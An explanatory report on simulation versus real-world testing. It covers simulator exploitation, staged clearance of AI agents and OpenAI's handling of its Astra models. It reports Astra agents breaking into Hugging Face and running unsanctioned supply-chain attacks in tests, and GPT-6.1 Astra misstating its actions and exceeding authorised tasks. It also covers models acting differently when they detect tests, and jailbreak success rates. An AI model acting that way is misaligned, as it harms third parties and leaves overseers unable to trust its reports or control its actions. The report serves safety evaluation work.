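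In April 2023 a lander from the Japanese company ispace crashed on the Moon. As it crossed the rim of a crater, its measured altitude rose sharply because the ground dropped by about 3 km. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. It estimated that the lander had reached the surface at an actual altitude of about 5 km, and the lander descended slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. ispace (2023) said it had changed the landing site after the main design review in 2021, and that its many simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. Repeating the simulations with a height map of that route could have shown the problem, provided they included the altitude sensor and the software that rejected its readings.

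### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training can make a simulator's errors more damaging, because it rewards a policy for finding situations where those errors help it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples of this long-standing problem from researchers who evolved virtual creatures. In one example, some of Karl Sims's virtual swimmers quickly twitched small body parts, which built up numerical errors that pushed them through the water.

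Kadian, Truong and colleagues found the same problem with a real robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They scanned a room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles and ran nine navigation policies along the same routes in the room and in the simulated copy, for 810 runs in total. With the settings of a 2019 competition, nearly all the policies reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

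One reason was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through the wall. Policies learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched an obstacle, so the shortcuts failed.

When the researchers turned off sliding and simulated motor noise, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality rose to 0.844. On a score that also accounted for path length, the simulator put five of 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine. The researchers had chosen these settings because they best matched the same real runs, so the match might be worse for new policies. Still, the sliding was a clear error that engineers could fix.

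Later developers did not always turn sliding off. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) disabled it for a navigation benchmark, but *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that the simulator still had it on by default. All but one of the published methods whose code the paper examined had switched it off. An assessor should therefore check the settings of the actual test, even if the simulator's faults are well known.

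In a more extreme case, Singh's study trained walking policies inside learned simulators and then tested them in a conventional physics engine, which stood in for reality. At most 0.2% of runs in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 runs in the physics engine. The simulators had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking that contained no falls, so they had no examples of how a fall begins. The policies had also moved into states far from the recorded ones. A few paired trials would reveal exploitation this severe, but a policy that exploits a simulator error only in rare situations could pass hundreds of them.

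Ordinary accuracy checks did not reliably predict which simulators would produce good policies. Singh adjusted a working simulator to match the physics engine and tested 18 of the resulting versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk properly. Running a policy already known to walk inside each simulator gave a much better ranking. However, a team building its first robot may not have such a policy. The check may also work less well on other simulators, since all the ones tested came from the same original.

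Choosing the version with the best simulated score creates a milder form of the problem, even if the simulator has no systematic bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that optimising a policy in simulation gives optimistic results even when the errors in the simulator's settings average zero. Suppose ten versions of a robot all succeed in 90% of real trials, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten simulated scores will average about 94.6%. If the pass mark is 93%, the operator would probably clear a version that should have failed. Repeating the simulation would reproduce the same errors, but real trials of the chosen version would avoid them, as long as the operator did not also use those trials to choose it.

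Engineers can also look for exploitable errors before they test a candidate. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing a learned simulator against policies that try to exploit it, because such policies can reveal errors that comparisons with recorded data miss. The warehouse operator could train a version of its controller solely to maximize its simulator score, then watch how it does so. If the simulated robot brakes by leaning on a shelf that never tips over, engineers know to correct the simulated shelf before relying on stopping distances near it.

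## How could AI agents be cleared in stages?

A company can clear an AI agent in stages by testing it in simulation, then letting it advise staff, then letting it act within limits that keep each mistake small and reversible. Aviation and medicine have long used similar stages, and AI developers adopted parts of the approach in 2026. However, these developers still approve most of their own stages. For the worst kinds of misuse, even the smallest real trial would be unacceptable.

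### What carries over from aircraft and medical devices?

| | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before testing | The design, its configuration and the requirements it must meet | The intended use, the trial plan and the measure of success |
| What simulation may replace | Flying time in pilot training, and some test flights between measured conditions | Some bench tests and, for artificial pancreas algorithms, animal tests |
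| Who checks it | An aviation regulator such as the FAA | The FDA, plus an ethics board for trials in people |
| How real exposure grows | Small steps in speed and load, then passenger service, then longer ocean routes | Animals, about a dozen patients, several hundred patients, general use |
| What is reported afterwards | Failures in service | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| How changes are re-approved | The regulator reviews the changed design, and a changed simulator may need a new evaluation | A new submission, unless the change falls within a plan the FDA has already authorised |

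Freezing the design before testing also works for AI agents, though the company also has to record the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Increasing exposure in small steps suits software even better than aircraft, because a company can give an agent 1% of its cases and take them back within minutes. Failure reporting applies to agents too, and reading an agent's logs can make failures easier to investigate.

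Frequent updates make staged clearance harder. An airliner's design stays much the same for years, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A six-month trial of the first model would have ended months after its successor came out. The FDA's advance authorisation of planned software changes suits frequent updates better.

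Another difference is that a stent has one job, while people ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything. A safety case covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A shop can specify that context for its refund agent, but the developer of the underlying model has a harder task because it can't know every use its customers will find.

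Unlike aircraft engines, AI agents also have users who want them to fail. An engine type that has run for 150,000 hours without a shutdown will probably be about as reliable next month. But a fraudster who finds a message that makes an agent pay out will use it again and may tell others, so the failure rate can rise suddenly even if the agent stays the same. The company therefore needs limits that hold even when someone has fooled the agent.

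### A refund agent in five stages

Suppose an online shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month and its staff decide 2% of them wrongly. The shop wants an agent to take over some of this work, and defines a serious error as paying more than the order cost, paying the wrong person or revealing another customer's data.

| Stage | Entry condition | Claim it tests | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
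| Simulated customers and payments | The shop has fixed the agent's version, tools, policy and pass marks | The agent applies the policy and resists known tricks | Any serious error |
| Replay of 5,000 past cases | 10,000 simulated runs without an unexplained serious error | The agent decides real requests at least as well as staff | More than 2% wrong decisions, or any serious error |
| Proposals that staff accept or reject | The agent has passed the replay | The agent copes with current customers, and staff catch its mistakes | Any serious error, or staff miss more than 10% of planted mistakes |
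| Payments of up to $20, held for 24 hours, with a limit of $1,000 a day | 3,000 proposals without a serious error | The agent pays correctly when nobody approves each payment | Any serious error, or an unexplained jump in refunds |
| Payments of up to $200, with a limit of $10,000 a day | 3,000 payments without a serious error, and proof that staff can stop the agent within five hours | Errors stay rare when larger payments attract more fraud | Any serious error, more than 2% wrong decisions in a weekly sample, or a burst of similar requests |

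After a stop, the agent goes back to the previous stage until the shop has found the cause.

Some of the staff's past decisions were wrong, so a second person should review every replayed case where the agent and the staff disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. The replay must also leave out any cases used to tune the agent. Past customers can't answer the agent's questions, so the replay gives little evidence of how the agent handles a conversation.

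The proposal stage adds real conversations, but staff who have seen 500 good proposals may accept the next one without reading it. The shop can check for this by planting 100 wrong proposals. If staff catch only 70, their approval is a much weaker safeguard than the shop may have assumed.

Once the agent can pay, the shop can limit the damage without knowing the failure rate:

largest loss = daily limit × days before somebody stops the agent

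With a limit of $1,000 and two days to notice a fault, the shop can lose at most $2,000, and less if the 24-hour hold lets staff cancel some payments. If the limit rises to $10,000, the possible loss rises to $20,000 unless staff notice sooner. Stopping the agent within about five hours brings the loss back to roughly $2,000, which is why this is a condition for entering the last stage. The payment system should enforce the limits, because a fraudster might persuade the agent to ignore an instruction. Money limits do not cover harms such as the disclosure of a customer's address, which the shop cannot undo, so it should keep such data from the agent unless the task requires it.

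By the rule of three, 3,000 payments without a serious error put the serious-error rate below 0.1%. At 250 payments a day, that would still allow one serious error every four days. The bound also applies only to the people who asked for small refunds. A $200 limit may attract organised fraud that wasn't worthwhile for $20, so the record from small payments is weaker evidence about large ones.

The shop can decide beforehand which stages the agent must repeat after each kind of update. An agent with a new model would repeat the simulation and replay, which might take a day, and then handle a small share of real requests. A new refund policy would require staff to decide past cases again under the new rules. A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses, gives the agent new ways to do harm, so the agent would start again from the first stage.

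### How OpenAI released one model and withheld another

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. In the research stage, it has no live internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that employees can later let the model use the wider internet, the messaging tool Slack, company code and internal infrastructure. It also reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

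GPT-6 Astra went through a version of this process. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, then planned a general release with restrictions on cybersecurity. A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking functions first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme, so real exposure would grow by type of user as well as by number.

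Some of the supporting evidence was simulated. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation and included nearby systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, targeted those systems in 56% of runs without safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, and that it was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope.

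The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite ranking from different simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software that others depend on, in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were also off in these runs. Both results can be correct, because a model may exceed its authorised scope in one situation and not in another. But then OpenAI's result of zero is good evidence of how Astra behaves in OpenAI's own test and weak evidence that it stays within its authorised scope in general.

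The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed OpenAI's internal tests, and in late September the company shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes misstated what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it did worse than its predecessor in both respects. An update can therefore be less safe than the version it replaces, which is a good reason not to let it inherit the old version's clearance.

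The decision also shows that test results can block a release without a regulator's order. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman described it as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under stronger commercial pressure, such as if customers wanted a model despite its dangers.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

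Developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) would require structured safety documents before the company could continue any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

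*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines by 卜, describes how the review would work. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run, though all three work for OpenAI. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case.

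*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that new safety practices at leading AI developers often fit poorly with established risk management, and may undermine it. Independent checking is one obvious difference. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

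- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

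Transluce's task is the closest to validating a simulator, because it examines the tests themselves. If those tests leave out a kind of failure, the other evidence in a safety case may look better than it should.

The assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic has offered METR broader access, but that access excludes subjects such as model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

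Time and volume also limit what outsiders can check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo's four months allow a closer look, but GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6 in under three months. The FAA and FDA can refuse an approval, while these assessors were announced as investigators who will, in most cases, publish their findings. Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

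### What the EU requires of real-world tests

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets rules for testing some AI systems on real people before they go on sale. It covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness. The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't respond, the test counts as approved unless national law says otherwise. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

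Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test. These conditions resemble the small-payment stage of the refund example, but a refund agent is probably not on the high-risk list, in which case the shop would not have to meet them.

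The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these testing rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

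Article 60 fits a lender's trial better than a test of a general agent on the internet, because a lender knows whose applications the system will assess and can ask for their consent. An agent that can send messages or break into computers may affect people who have never heard of the test. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes what a model can do.

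### Does only real use reveal real failures?

The argument for early real use is that designers cannot simulate what they haven't thought of. Customers at Anthropic's office shop treated haggling as a game, and a sharp rise in one kind of misbehaviour did not show up in OpenAI's replayed conversations. Real use is also more informative when a model recognises tests, because it may behave differently in them. On this view, a long period of simulation mainly delays the discovery of failures until the agent has more users.

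The argument against real trials is that they can cause the harm they are meant to measure. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft falling during a test flight on people "who weren't even passengers". Unlike a patient in a device trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk. AISI also ran tests on the live internet in July 2026. Such tests are more realistic than a closed simulation but can put outside systems within an agent's reach.

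Much of the disagreement comes from people having different trials in mind. The shop's trial can lose about $2,000 of the shop's own money, so several more months of simulation would be hard to justify. An agent that can hack and has open internet access could do damage with no clear upper limit, mostly to strangers. More realism is a poor reason to run such a trial unless the tester can first cap the damage.

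A tester can often get some of the realism without the full risk. For example, real customers can talk to an agent that cannot make payments, or an agent can attack real software on a machine with no outside connection. OpenAI took a similar step when it cut its most advanced training off from the live internet, but its models still gain wider access once employees use them, so outsiders can be exposed to risk before public release.

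### Should a simulated failure count for more than a simulated pass?

Under one proposal, a simulated failure can block a release, but a simulated pass cannot permit one. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an agent, of which 10 are dangerous. Six of the dangerous versions fail the simulation. Faults in the simulator also cause 9 of the 90 safe versions to fail.

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Share that are dangerous |
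|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Passed | 4 | 81 | about 5% |

Before the test, each version had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A failure raises this to 40%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. A pass lowers it to about 5%, which may still be far too high for a release.

The same numbers support the main objection, since 9 of the 15 blocked versions were safe. More tests would block more safe versions. If a safe agent faces ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A developer that loses months to such failures will be tempted to drop the strictest tests, or to dismiss the next real failure as another false alarm.

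AISI's results for Astra may contain artefacts of this kind. According to Eastern Eye, AISI said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model's behaviour. Astra might have attacked less often if it had believed the targets were real. That would lower the estimated danger but wouldn't justify ignoring the failures, because Astra sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything unlisted was out of scope, and Anthropic's models have mistaken real targets for simulated ones.

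A workable rule would let the developer lift a block by showing what caused the failure. Suppose the simulated payment system paid the same refund twice because it lacked a check that the real one has. Engineers could repeat the case on the real system with a test account, correct the simulator and run all the tests again. Someone outside the team should confirm the explanation, since the team benefits if the fault is in the simulator rather than the agent. If nobody can explain the failure, the block should stay.

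The other half of the proposal is too strict, because no agent would leave the simulator if a simulated pass could never permit anything. A more reasonable rule would let a pass permit the next stage, as long as the company can bear that stage's worst outcome. The FDA did this when it accepted results from virtual diabetes patients as grounds for a supervised trial. In the shop, a simulated pass would lead to the replay and then to proposals, but never directly to $200 payments.

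### When no real trial is acceptable

A developer can't let someone attempt a biological attack to find out whether its safeguards would stop it, so it has to break that question into parts it can test without causing the harm.

The first part is whether the model is capable enough to help. Developers can measure hacking ability on real software in isolation. During one such test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it is reporting to the software's maintainers. Biological ability is harder to measure because testers have to rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which may leave out the most difficult steps. Safeguards matter much less if the model clearly lacks the ability, but if it has the ability, as OpenAI concluded about Astra's hacking, the case for release has to depend on them.

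Average results are a poor guide to safeguards, because attackers try again. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup> ≈ 83%

The real chance could be much lower, because other software also checks requests and OpenAI can restrict suspicious accounts. It could also be higher, because attackers learn from each refusal. The rule of three doesn't help either, because its bound assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, and attackers will look for different ones.

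Releasing an agent to trusted users first reduces the danger, but it also limits what the developer can learn. Vetted defenders can show whether the restrictions hinder honest work, but few of them will try to cause a disaster. Developers can also hire people to attack the safeguards, using harmless targets in place of real ones, and measure how quickly the monitoring catches them. This tests the parts of the defence together, but only against the methods those people think of.

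For these risks, it is easiest to defend the rule that failing in simulation blocks release but passing is not enough to allow it. A false alarm would delay release by some months, while a missed danger could kill many people. A developer that cannot explain a serious simulated failure should keep the dangerous function from the public, even if most such failures turn out to be artefacts of the simulation. A developer that hosts the model itself can also withdraw access when a new method of attack appears, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies.
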